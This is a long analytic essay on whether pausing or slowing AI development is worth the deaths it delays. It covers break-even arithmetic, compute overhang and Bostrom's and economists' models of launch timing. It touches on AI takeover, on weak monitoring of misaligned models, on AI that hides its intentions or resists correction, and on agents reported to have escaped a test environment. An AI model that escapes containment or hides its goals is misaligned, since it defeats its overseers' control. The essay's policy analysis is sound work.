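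Here *p* is the probability of catastrophe, *s* is the share of deaths that AI would avert, and *q* is the yearly chance of extinction from another cause that superintelligence would have prevented. McAleese uses an estimate of 1 in 10,000 per century for all natural disasters together, which makes *q* only about 0.0001 percentage points. If *p* and *s* are both 50%, the delay has to remove about 0.19 percentage points from *p*. McAleese guesses that it would remove about five times that much.

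Engineered plagues and other human-made dangers are a more serious worry, but to cancel a gain of one point a year, they would need to carry a yearly extinction risk of about 1.6%, which would make extinction more likely than not within fifty years. Some of these dangers also come from AI. Amodei lists bioterrorism among the misuses he fears, and delaying frontier AI would postpone that danger too.

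The one-point estimate is the weak part. McAleese got it by dividing one guess by another, and he calls both very uncertain. He assumed steady progress because he expected more researchers, and experiments on models closer to the final ones, to roughly make up for the easy problems running out. A year's delay would be worth five points if alignment took ten years of work at the 2022 pace, but if it took 250, its benefits would only just offset its harms.

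Amodei thinks the probability of catastrophe depends on how carefully companies train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong. A delay matters because it lets people make these choices differently. A company that spends the extra months as it would have anyway gains little.

### Whether safety research is keeping up

In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of alignment training and safeguards. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it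 looked from outside.

Safety that depends on limited ability disappears as ability grows, so if METR is right, Anthropic's models will become dangerous at some point unless its alignment work improves faster than its models do. METR later found that AI had nearly doubled the speed of Anthropic's progress, which suggests that this point is getting closer. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) treats that finding as substantial evidence that superintelligence is less than two years away without a slowdown, and gives a median estimate of perhaps early 2028. They conclude that if the leading company fails to solve alignment in time, avoiding catastrophe will often require a pause or aggressive pacing within six to twelve months.

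AI also speeds up safety research, so the amount of safety work people finish before each gain in capability matters more than the number of months a delay lasts. Larsen and Dean's compute plan would change that balance directly. In their example, capabilities research falls from 64% to 19% of a company's computing power, while other research, including safety, rises from 4% to 11%. Capabilities research then gets less than twice as much computing power as other research, down from sixteen times as much. A rule that halted all AI research for a year would not change this ratio.

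Larsen and Dean still think the year their plan might gain is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. They would use it to set up a more durable policy. Amodei expects an extra year or two to help much more, and part of his disagreement with the AI Futures Project is about how much remaining risk is tolerable. Lifland wants to prevent the development of existentially dangerous AI until researchers know with high confidence how to build it safely. He describes the companies' plans to use AI to speed up safety research as nebulous.

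Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 10% and a two-year delay would halve it. If AI would avert half of all deaths, the delay needs to reduce that probability by only about 0.67 percentage points to break even, and it reduces it by five. The graveyard argument would therefore fail against both Amodei, who could fairly say that the slowdown had greatly reduced the risk, and Lifland, who could object that a 5% chance of killing everyone is nowhere near safe.

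Institutions could use the time as well. Amodei wants outside evaluators to confirm that a company has taken adequate care, and society to have a say in how people use the technology. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect in mid-2028 at the earliest, which is later than Jurkovic's median date for superintelligence. A one-year delay to superintelligence would let those measures take effect first.

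### When to spend the time

If alignment researchers learn most from the most capable models, a later delay is worth more than an earlier one. Alexander applies this idea in his fallback plan for a world that cannot agree on a global pause. The companies that take alignment seriously would pause together for as long as their joint lead over the next competitor lasts, perhaps two months or six. They would wait until the last moment to pause, so that AI systems just short of superintelligence could do the alignment research.

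Alexander himself calls this a dangerous plan. The companies would have to recognise the last moment when it came, and they would be relying on work by systems whose alignment was in doubt. Jurkovic's dates also leave little room for error, since someone who expects AI research to automate itself during 2027 cannot safely plan to slow down in 2028.

An early pause makes more sense if it is long. Alexander would prefer a global pause lasting decades, which would give people time to work on alignment theory or even to raise human intelligence. But the six-month pause proposed in the 2023 letter would have been spent when researchers had the least to learn from, though it might still have helped governments prepare.

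### Computing power that accumulates

While a pause bars companies from training stronger models, chips keep getting cheaper, and researchers may keep finding ways to train a given model with less computation. When the pause ends, companies can use all of these gains at once. Safety researchers call this stored-up capacity a compute overhang, and fear that it would make progress more abrupt than if nobody had paused.

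*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) reports that the price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945. It also reports that, in computer vision, the computation needed to reach a given performance halved about every nine months.

| Length of pause | Computation the same money buys afterwards | The same, if training methods also kept improving |
|---|---|---|
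| 90 days | 6 to 9% more | about a third more |
| 5 years | 3 to 6 times as much | 300 to 600 times as much |

The last column is an upper estimate for a true pause, since researchers improve their methods partly by training large models. It leaves out any data centres built during the pause. The overhang from a 90-day wait is small, but a five-year pause that stopped only the largest training runs could end with a dangerous jump in capability.

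A cap on research computing creates an overhang of its own. The company in Larsen and Dean's example would still own its chips, so it could more than triple its capabilities research on the day the cap ended. A regulator could avoid most of the jump by raising the cap in steps, but that would lengthen the delay. An agreement that also limited chip production would reduce the overhang, but patients and other users would have less computing power in the meantime.

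### Who takes the lead

If a slowdown binds only careful developers, the others will determine how fast AI advances. This was the first of the objections Grace had heard in 2022, and it applies to both companies and countries.

Amodei thinks that a leading company can lead others to adopt safer practices, because they compete with it for staff and customers. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. If he is right about the effect on safety practices, a company that stops alone loses some influence over safety as well as its revenue. This is one reason he wants coordination, which would let companies stop without losing their commercial advantage.

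Alexander's *Against SURA* criticises people who want companies to stop unilaterally and raise awareness even if they expect the race to go on without them. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, answers with what he considers a better version, in which a company could stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. The company would lose some of its lead but would not concede the race. Such a pause would cause very few deaths because other companies would keep advancing, but for the same reason it would reduce the risk only if they joined in.

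The length of the American lead over China roughly limits how long the United States can delay. Abu Baker (2026), in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform*, argues that the United States could slow down for a month without falling behind China. A reply to that post suggests measuring the lead with a capabilities index published by the research group Epoch AI. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released on 23 October 2026, scored 162 on the index. An American model had first passed that score six months earlier, on 23 April. A six-month lead would be long enough for the delays that Lifland expects from a 60-to-90-day waiting period, but not for Amodei's year or two. The true lead may be longer, because the index cannot score models that companies have not released.

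Lifland wants an early pause partly to convince China that the United States is serious. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the race, and try to slow China by other means. The pause would then have reduced the US lead and led to some deaths, for a smaller gain in safety.

### Whether a pause would ever end

Break-even figures apply only if a delay ends on schedule. In 2023, Barnett gave a 10 to 50% chance that society would impose legal restrictions with no fixed end date that delayed advanced AI by more than ten years. Governments might ban the technology outright, extend a temporary pause (as Germany did with a three-month nuclear moratorium in 2011), or write rules so strict that nobody could comply.

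Some past moratoriums were brief, and others led to lasting restrictions. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 halt on recombinant DNA research, and the 2014 moratorium on making viruses more dangerous also ended quickly. But a 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty in 1963, and bans on human cloning and on editing inheritable genes may never end.

Barnett expected AI to join the second group because nobody knows how to prove that an AI is not hiding its intentions, so a pause that lasts until companies prove their systems safe could last for decades. A government that expects the overhang to cause a sudden jump in capabilities when the pause ends also has a reason to keep it in place. His argument is strongest against rules that end only on proof of safety. It applies less forcefully to Amodei's waiting period, which lapses for each model unless an agency lengthens it.

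Lost investment could prolong a pause even after the law allowed companies to resume. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that only cheaper chips and growing investment drive AI progress. In wolajacy's view, investment depends on momentum and market mood, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of scarce funding. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate existential risk, and thinks now may be the best chance anyone will get to build it.

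By wolajacy's own account, though, chips would keep getting cheaper. If investment permanently fell by nine-tenths, the same computing power would become affordable again after seven to ten years at the historical rate of price decline. That delay is long, though not "never", and could cause a great many deaths. If AI would avert half of all deaths, the pause would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by roughly 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points to compensate.

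Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, finds the fear of a permanent stop to AI development hard to understand. She compares it to a person on fire refusing to let anyone put out the flames in case they never get warm again. She argues that forever is a long time, and that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, "you're probably not going to forget about it". She thinks people who worry about a permanent stop assume that today's society is much more capable of acting than any later one will be.

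Grace is probably right that society would not forget AI, but her 2022 essay contains the best evidence that remembering is not enough to prevent long delays. She listed valuable technologies that people had held back, to show that restraint is common. One was a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills 500,000 people a year. The FDA banned human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s. She also described penicillin, which came late although nobody was trying to hold it back. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that mould affected bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was a well-known problem that killed about 300,000 Americans a year. A thirty-year halt to AI would be temporary in Grace's sense, but if AI would avert half of all deaths, the halt would need to lower the probability of catastrophe by 11 percentage points to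 break even.

Barnett's essay also contains an argument against his own fear. He points out that countries cannot even stamp out tax havens, and that a country which broke an AI ban could become immensely rich. The ban would also get harder to enforce each year as computing power got cheaper. He estimated that training a human-level AI might eventually take computing power that cost only about $1 million in 2023, and that at the historical rate the price would fall to between $30,000 and $100,000 in a decade. He concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would probably require a global police state. A commenter replied that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted a police state. If so, Barnett's worst outcome is unlikely, and the pressures that make a pause hard to enforce also make it unlikely to last forever by accident.

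His range of 10 to 50% covers long restrictions from any cause, including those that governments would impose without a short pause first. Only the probability added by a short pause is relevant to the graveyard argument. Suppose a one-year pause raises the chance of a twenty-year ban by five percentage points. The expected delay then doubles to two years, as does the reduction in risk needed to justify the pause. That is a large increase, but a pause that reduced risk by several percentage points would still be justified.

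A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI pause can be the best course of action*, argues that a five-year pause can be right even if the risk of ruin is only 5%, although people would die preventable deaths in the meantime. By the break-even calculation, such a pause would have to remove more than a third of that risk if AI would avert half of all deaths. The post says that anyone worried about how a pause would end should judge the best pause campaigners could realistically get, not one that ignores every side effect. Barnett would answer that campaigners do not control the result, because people who fear for their jobs or dislike change might keep a ban going long after safety researchers were satisfied.

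### Slowing down to avoid a stop

Rao's maxim is that slow AI ends up as fast AI. If that is right, the fear of a permanent pause is a reason to favour pacing. Rao, who does not follow the main safety movement, first posted his defence of the maxim on 13 September, the day after Amodei's essay. Four days later, he published a piece with a subtitle mocking effective altruists' promise to solve AI safety as a second problem on top of the first.

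Rushing is most likely to cause delay by causing an accident. Cruise lost its permits after one crash, and thalidomide led to the drug rules of 1962. Jurkovic already advises safety advocates to press Washington for a pause if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face attack happens in the next six months. If a two-year slowdown lowered the chance of a twenty-year ban by ten percentage points, it would cause no net expected delay, and any reduction in extinction risk would come without added delay. This assumes that slower work would prevent the accident. A slowdown might instead get voters used to restrictions, as Barnett feared.

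Leicht prefers pacing AI to pausing it because he thinks it would be a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position, whereas a government that paces AI can let it speed up again whenever security is good enough. A company that keeps training and selling models is also more likely to keep its investors, whom wolajacy expects a full stop to scare away.

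## Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

If waiting makes a launch safer while people go on dying, there should be a best time to launch. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is the most developed attempt to calculate it. He quantifies his comparison with heart surgery, in which a better surgeon represents progress in AI safety, and calculates when the patient should have the operation. He treats the launch as a single event, although he accepts that real deployment may be gradual.

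### Launching now or never

Bostrom assumes that, without superintelligence, the average person now alive has 40 years left. This is roughly the gap between global life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). With superintelligence, he supposes medicine could keep everyone's yearly chance of dying at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average.

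If launching has a probability *p* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *p*) × 1,400 > 40,

which means when *p* is below 97%. The general condition also allows for a change in how good life is:

*p* < 1 − (*q₀ m₁*) ÷ (*q₁ m₀*).

Here *m₀* and *m₁* are the yearly chances of dying (the mortality hazards) before and after a successful launch, which are 1/40 and 1/1,400. The weights *q₀* and *q₁* measure the quality of life before and after. If life after the launch were twice as good, the limit would rise to 98.6%.

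The 97% limit depends on defeating ageing. If superintelligence only extended the average remaining life from 40 years to 60, the limit would fall to 33%, or to 67% if life also became twice as good. These are still large risks, but someone who expects nothing more radical than better cancer drugs cannot use the 97% figure.

The comparison is also with never launching superintelligence, which few people propose. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually. Most of the dispute is about whether to launch now or later.

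### When to stop waiting

Suppose that safety research lowers the risk by a constant proportion *k* each year, so that after *t* years it has fallen from *p₀* to *p* = *p₀* e^(−*kt*). People's expected remaining years are then

(1 − e^(−*m₀t*)) ÷ *m₀* + e^(−*m₀t*) × (1 − *p*) ÷ *m₁*.

The first term is the time they live before the launch. The second is the chance that they live until the launch, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times 1,400 years.

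The best date is easiest to find by asking what one more year of waiting does. It gives people a year of ordinary life, and it makes the launch safer, which is worth 1,400 × *k* × *p* years. But each person also has a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch and losing the (1 − *p*) × 1,400 years it offered, an expected loss of 35 × (1 − *p*) years. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains equal the loss:

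1 + 1,400 *kp* = 35 (1 − *p*).

With the hazards as symbols, this becomes a rule to launch once the risk has fallen to

*p* = (*m₀* − *m₁*) ÷ (*m₀* + *k*).

The formula for the best launch date in Bostrom's first appendix leads to the same rule. He states safety progress as a yearly percentage, so his "10% a year" corresponds to a *k* of 0.105.

The table applies the rule to a starting risk of 50%.

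| Safety progress (*k*) | Launch once the risk is at or below | Best wait from 50% | People now alive who die waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | none | none |
| 0.10 | 19% | 9.5 years | 21% |
| 1 | 2.4% | 3 years | 7% |

The middle rate, *k* = 0.10, gives the longest wait. At *k* = 0.01, the first year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk, worth 7 years of life, and adds one ordinary year. The chance of dying during that year carries an expected loss of 17.5 years, which exceeds the gain of 8, so the patient should not wait for a surgeon who improves this slowly. At *k* = 0.10, each year's improvement outweighs the expected loss from dying while waiting for almost a decade. At *k* = 1, the risk falls by almost two-thirds each year and is soon too low to be worth reducing further. With a starting risk of 50%, the optimal wait is longest, at about 9.6 years, when *k* is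 about 0.08. If *k* is below 0.024, the patient should not wait at all.

Bostrom's rule sets a level of risk rather than a number of years, so if safety research makes the expected progress, next year's calculation gives a wait one year shorter. This answers a commenter under his post of the paper on the forum LessWrong, who worried that the wait would never end because people alive next year could run the same calculation and again decide to wait three years. Bostrom worries about procrastination for a different reason. The people in charge may never be very old or very sick, so they may always have a personal interest in waiting longer.

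### Two uncertain inputs

The answer depends heavily on *k*, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), another model of how fast to develop AI, points out that nobody has measured it. Gan assumes that a twelve-month pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a *k* of about 0.63. If progress continued at that rate, Bostrom's rule would give a wait of nearly five years, starting from 75%. McAleese guesses that the probability would fall by one percentage point a year, starting from 50%. That corresponds to an initial *k* of only 0.02, and the rule would favour launching immediately.

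Yet McAleese's delay easily passed the break-even test earlier. The results differ mainly because Bostrom assumes a much higher death rate. To keep the mathematics simple, he converts 40 years of remaining life into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Only about 0.75% of people actually die each year, because most people now alive are young and will die decades from now. At a 50% risk, a year's delay is worthwhile under his rule if it reduces the risk by about 1.2 percentage points. With the actual death rate, a reduction of less than 0.4 points is enough.

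This assumption makes the best waits too short. With the actual death rate, the 9.5-year wait in the table becomes roughly 15 to 20 years, depending on how quickly deaths rise as today's population ages. The three-year wait becomes a little over four. Bostrom's conclusion that most waits should be short is therefore better supported if safety research moves quickly than if it moves at a moderate pace.

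### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three features of how people value their own futures. The table shows the cumulative effect as he adds each one. The waits are Bostrom's own figures, and the second column follows from his formulas.

| Version of the model | Risk below which launching now beats never launching | Best wait: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling 1% a year |
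|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 97% | 8 months | 9.4 years | none |
| Later years count less (3% a year) | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | 72% | none | 6.7 years | none |
| Each extra year is also worth less than the last | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting means valuing a year of life less because it comes later. At 3% a year, 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 undiscounted years, and 40 years are worth about 18. The 1,400 years are then worth less than twice as much as the 40 years people already have, instead of 35 times as much, and the limit drops from 97% to 44%. Someone who accepts the usual discount rates of economics should therefore not quote the 97% figure.

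A better quality of life after the launch shortens the best wait, because every year of waiting is a year of the worse life. It also reverses the effect of impatience. With a 50% risk falling by 10% a year and no change in quality, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best wait from 10.4 years to 12.5. If life after the launch is twice as good, the same increase shortens the wait from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

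A better life after superintelligence would shorten the optimal wait before launch, but only up to a point. If life became ten times as good, the best wait at a 3% discount rate would still be 4.1 years, and even if it became infinitely good, the wait would be about three and a half years. This is because a better life also means a greater loss if the launch fails and destroys the chance of reaching it.

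The last row accounts for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether to double their remaining lifespan or die on the spot, so Bostrom assumes that an extra decade is worth more to someone with 30 years left than to someone with 1,390. He takes the strength of this effect from studies in health economics. Including it lengthens most waits a little, but the risks people accept remain very high. If the risk starts at 50%, launching at the best time has a 21% chance of killing everyone if the risk falls by 10% a year, and a 48% chance if it falls by 1%. The risk at launch drops to about 4% only if it falls by 50% a year.

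### A burst of safety work near the end

The pace of safety research will probably change over time. Bostrom expects a burst of progress once researchers have the finished system, because they can then probe it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to speed up their work. He expects diminishing returns after that, as the easier problems run out. In one scenario, he supposes that such a system exists today and divides the time before launch into four stages.

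| Stage | Length | Fall in risk, per year | Share of the original risk left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very rapid | 3.6 months | 70% | 70% |
| Fast | 1 year | 25% | 52% |
| Slow | 5 years | 5% | 40% |
| Very slow | indefinite | 2% | – |

At a starting risk of 1%, the best choice is to launch immediately. At 5%, it is to pause for 3.6 months, at 20% or 50% for 1.3 years, and at 80% or more for 6.3 years. Each of these pauses ends when one of the stages ends, so they largely reflect the stage lengths Bostrom chose. If the fast stage ended after three years instead of 1.3, the best pause from 50% would also last about three years. Bostrom advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers. The more general lesson is that a pause should last while safety work is going quickly and end when it slows down.

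If time with the finished system is so productive, it may be worth finishing it sooner. Suppose the system would normally take five years to build, and the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% a year in the meantime. If people could speed up development as much as they liked, the best plan would be to build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than without intervention. Bostrom summarizes this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

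The advice to develop superintelligence quickly and then pause before launch comes from scenarios in which AI cannot cause a catastrophe before anyone launches it, and the burst of safety progress is just as large after hurried development as after careful work. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats training a stronger model as dangerous in itself, because nobody yet knows the model's properties. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, so a dangerous system might also escape during the pause. If rushing made an escape more likely, or left researchers less prepared to use the burst, the case for developing superintelligence quickly would weaken, but the case for pausing would remain.

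Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when a leading developer uses up its lead to take extra precautions. Such a pause requires no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. A six-month lead would cover the very rapid stage in his scenario, but not the 1.3-year pause he finds best at a 50% risk. A longer pause would require competitors or governments to cooperate. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors verify the suspension.

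Government action brings other dangers. An exemption for national security could move AI work into the military, where there might be less transparency and less competent safety research. An early pause that seemed pointless could make people unwilling to pause later, when pausing would help more. Bostrom does not endorse any particular policy.

### Changes in the death rate, and safety tests

All of these waits assume that people keep dying at today's rate until the launch. If the death rate instead fell to its post-launch level as soon as the system existed, the best pause in the scenario above would rise from 1.3 years to 6.3 for a starting risk of 50%, and from 6.3 years to 18 for a starting risk of 80%. With a discount rate of 1.5% instead of 3%, those pauses would last about 15 and 34 years. If the death rate doubled, perhaps because nearly finished AI helped people make weapons, the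 best pause for a starting risk of 20% would fall to less than seven months.

Bostrom also considers the case where nobody knows how risky a launch would be. He gives equal probability to seven starting risks between 1% and 99%, and supposes that researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth. The chance of failing a test equals the current risk. A system with a 10% chance of killing everyone therefore passes 90% of the time, and one with a 20% chance passes 80% of the time, so the tests are much better at identifying very dangerous systems than at telling these two apart.

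The best plan then has no fixed date: people launch soon if the system keeps passing its tests, and keep working on it if it fails. In the four-stage scenario, the average wait is 1.4 years for a system that started at 1% risk and 8.9 years for one that started at 99%. Compared with the best fixed pause, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to about 5 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. If the slow stage is twice as productive, testing instead shortens the wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and slightly raises the risk. People are better off on average in both cases. Bostrom points out that tests are useful only if the people in charge would let a bad result stop a launch.

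### Binder's earlier model

Bostrom was not the first to balance a one-off risk from launching against a steady risk from waiting. Binder, whose 2021 model Bostrom cites, tried to maximise the chance that humanity survives to benefit from superintelligence. The best time to launch is when the chance of success stops growing faster, in proportion, than the background risk of extinction uses it up. If that background risk is *λ* a year and the launch risk falls at rate *k*, people should launch once the launch risk has fallen to

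*p* = *λ* ÷ (*λ* + *k*).

This rule is almost the same as Bostrom's, but it uses humanity's yearly chance of extinction in place of each person's yearly chance of death. Binder assumed an extinction risk of 0.1% a year and a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, which means launching when the launch risk reaches about 1%. With the same safety progress, the threshold under Bostrom's rule is 19%. If the launch risk starts at 50%, the wait is about 39 years under Binder's rule and less than ten under Bostrom's.

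Binder also expected people who care mainly about their own survival to accept larger risks than would be best for humanity. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction, for example in a nuclear war, would launch at a risk of about 9%. A new safety technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could then backfire by persuading that government to launch instead of waiting for still safer methods.

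### Objections to the 97% figure

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the catastrophe probability can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies. One commenter on Bostrom's post noticed that launching at a 97% risk would then be equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. The commenter thought almost everyone would find that horrible, and that a 97% chance of killing everyone was worse, because if only 97% of people died, the survivors could have children and rebuild.

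Bostrom replied that the 97% figure shows only when a launch raises life expectancy, not that the risk is acceptable. He thought there might also be a moral difference between killing people at random and allowing a technology to go ahead, and he noted that the killing would make lifespans much more unequal. The commenter answered that the later models also favour launching at high risk. For example, with a starting risk of 50% that falls by 5% a year, the basic timing model favours launching while the chance of killing everyone is still 32%. Bostrom's reply is a good answer to people who quote the 97% as a recommendation, but the 32% comes from a model that already lets people wait.

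In *full speed ahead*, Häggström reads the paper as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he finds abhorrent. This reading fits Bostrom's advice to reach the capability quickly and his finding that people should usually launch at once if the starting risk is low. It fits less well when the starting risk is high. If the risk is 80% and falls by 10% a year, the basic model gives a wait of almost 14 years, about as long as the AI Futures Project wants with its target of 2040. Their disagreement is then about the size of the risk and the speed of safety research, which the model cannot settle.

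### Missing alternatives and outcomes

Several commenters objected that Bostrom compares superintelligence with a world in which medicine never gets much better. He shows how the best launch date would change if death rates fell for reasons other than superintelligence, but never estimates how likely that is. If ordinary medical progress raised the average remaining life to 100 years, the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching would only fall from 97% to 93%. But with *k* at 0.10 and an initial risk of 50%, the best wait would rise from 9.5 years to about 18.

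Others suggested cryonics, freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them later. If it works, a person who dies during the delay loses much less. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or in treatments for ageing would justify a longer wait. He thought present preservation methods had a decent chance of already being good enough, but almost nobody uses them, and progress against ageing has been slow. He gave no probability for either.

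A commenter also pointed out that some outcomes could be worse than death, such as an AI obeying a few powerful people who keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Bostrom's models have only two outcomes, a long, good life for everyone or death for everyone. If a launch might lead to lasting misery, the limit on acceptable risk would need to be lower than his formulas give. The formulas also assume that everyone alive at a successful launch receives the full 1,400 years of life, though the benefits might not reach everyone.

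### Children and the survival of humanity

Jan Kulveit objected in the comments that people want more than long and pleasant lives for themselves. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end, and many want to live in a world they can understand. A real patient can refuse an operation for such reasons, but Bostrom's calculation does not include them.

Bostrom answered that the analysis only informs the patient, who still makes the final decision. He had also considered concern for family, such as a grandmother who wants a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they want an earlier one for her sake. He thinks such wishes roughly cancel out. This doesn't address the wish that humanity should continue after everyone now alive has died, which Bostrom accepts would need a separate analysis that he set aside. He told critics that he would not defend the person-affecting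 view as correct, only as one part of a more plausible view.

Another commenter rebuilt the basic model to see how much that omission matters. Suppose the starting risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year. For people who think only of themselves, the best wait is eight months, which gives them an average of 1,120 more years. If they would give up a tenth of those years for the sake of future generations, leaving about 1,008, they could wait eleven years. The chance of extinction at launch would then fall from about 19% to 6%. If they would give up half, the wait would be at least 28 years in every case the commenter tested. Life expectancy changes little for several years on either side of the best date, so even a modest concern for humanity's survival can justify postponing the launch by a decade.

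## Economists' models of growth against extinction risk

Bostrom measures the benefits of superintelligence mainly in years of life, while economists who study the same choice usually start with money. They imagine a planner deciding for society whether faster growth from AI is worth a chance that everyone dies. Their answers range from refusing a 0.3% risk to accepting a 91% risk, and most of the difference comes from a few assumptions.

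### Comparing wealth with survival

Economists weigh growth against extinction risk using a utility function, which assigns a level of well-being to each level of consumption. An extra dollar helps a poor person more than a rich one, so the function flattens as consumption rises, and its "curvature" measures how quickly. At a curvature of 1, known as logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. At any curvature above 1, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume.

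The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, sets the scale from American policy, which values a year of life at about $250,000. That is roughly six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes in a year. If *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's level, a curvature of 2 makes the well-being in a year

7 − 1 ÷ *c*,

which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better, so it cannot compensate for much risk of losing all one's remaining years. Logarithmic utility reaches 7 when consumption is 2.7 times today's level, and then keeps rising.

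### Jones's thresholds

In Jones's first model, each year of using AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. The planner decides how many years to use it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

*value of a year of life* < *extra growth* ÷ *yearly risk of extinction*,

with life measured in years of consumption. The right-hand side is 10. The left-hand side starts at 6 and rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose. Under logarithmic utility it takes 40 years to reach 10. By then consumption has grown 55-fold, and the planner has accepted a one in three chance of extinction. With a curvature of 2, the planner stops after 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4%.

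If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right-hand side falls to 5 and the planner never starts. Jones says both risk figures are "completely made up", and nobody could tell them apart in practice. The answer also depends on how much people already consume. With a curvature of 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, a country with half of American consumption would use AI for about 11 years and accept an 11% risk.

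Jones's second model is closer to Bostrom's. A single launch raises growth from 2% a year to 10% for good, or kills everyone at once. With a curvature of 2, the total well-being from a future with growth rate *g* is

*U* = 7 ÷ *r* − 1 ÷ (*r* + *g*),

where *r* is the discount rate plus the yearly chance of dying. Jones sets each at 1%, so *r* is 2%. Without AI, *U* is 325, and with AI it is 342. The planner should launch only if the chance of survival is above 325 ÷ 342, which means a risk below 4.9%. The limit is 35% under nearly logarithmic utility and 1.9% at a curvature of 3. Even if AI delivered infinite consumption immediately, the limit at a curvature of 2 would be only 7.1%.

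These limits rise sharply if AI also lengthens lives. If it halves the death rate, *r* falls to 1.5%, *U* with AI rises to 458, and the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29%. At a curvature of 3, the acceptable risk rises from 1.9% to 26.5%. The value of longer life isn't capped the way the value of money is. Jones describes longer life as "in the same units" as extinction risk, since both change people's chance of being alive.

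So the graveyard argument's emphasis on medicine over wealth is justified. But halving the death rate is a very large gain, doubling life expectancy in the model from 100 years to 200. If AI cut the death rate by only a tenth, the acceptable extinction risk would be just under 10%.

All these limits compare launching now with never launching. Jones notes that it may be better to wait until the risk cannot be reduced any further. His formulas can also give the smallest reduction in risk that would justify a one-year delay. With a starting risk of 2% and a curvature of 2, that reduction is 0.16 percentage points if AI brings only growth, 0.25 if it also averts a tenth of deaths, and 0.61 if it averts half. Lost growth accounts for about 0.16 points of each figure. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post that adds pauses to Jones's model, finds in its corrected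 results that some pause is optimal in some cases.

### A limit of 0.28%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a far stricter limit. They study AI that can do all economically valuable work and takes over the main decisions in society. In their central case, growth rises from 1.75% a year to 30%, the curvature of utility is 1.5 and the discount rate is 3%. Under these assumptions, the planner should accept a one-off risk of extinction only if it is below 0.28%.

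They also consider AI that becomes dangerous later because its goals no longer suit people and it resists correction. Their planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after the takeover. If the danger instead kept growing with consumption, the planner would never build the AI.

Part of the gap with Jones comes from the curvature of the utility function. Under logarithmic utility, the same growth and discount rates give a limit of 45%. Growiec and Prettner prefer a curvature above 1 because most estimates from people's behaviour are in that range, and Jones also finds the results of logarithmic utility unappealing.

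The value of life matters more. Jones fits his utility function to what Americans pay to avoid risks. Growiec and Prettner instead set well-being to zero at subsistence consumption, the level below which people die. Their published limits are consistent with present consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence. With a utility curvature of 1.5, that makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for someone who consumes $40,000 a year. With Jones's value of life and everything else unchanged, the limit would be about 16%.

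The 0.28% figure is therefore weak evidence that society should refuse to accept small risks in exchange for growth. It also excludes the benefit of longer lives, which Growiec and Prettner acknowledge would favour launching.

### Why the thresholds differ

The table lists the highest one-off risk at which launching is better than never launching. The discount rates are net of births, because a growing population gives the future more weight.

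| Model | What a successful launch brings | Curvature | Discount rate | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | 1.5 | 3% | 0.28% |
| Jones | 10% growth | 2 | 1% | 4.9% |
| Jones | Infinite consumption | 2 | 1% | 7.1% |
| Jones | 10% growth, lives twice as long | 2 | 1% | 29% |
| Jones | 10% growth | about 1 | 1% | 35% |
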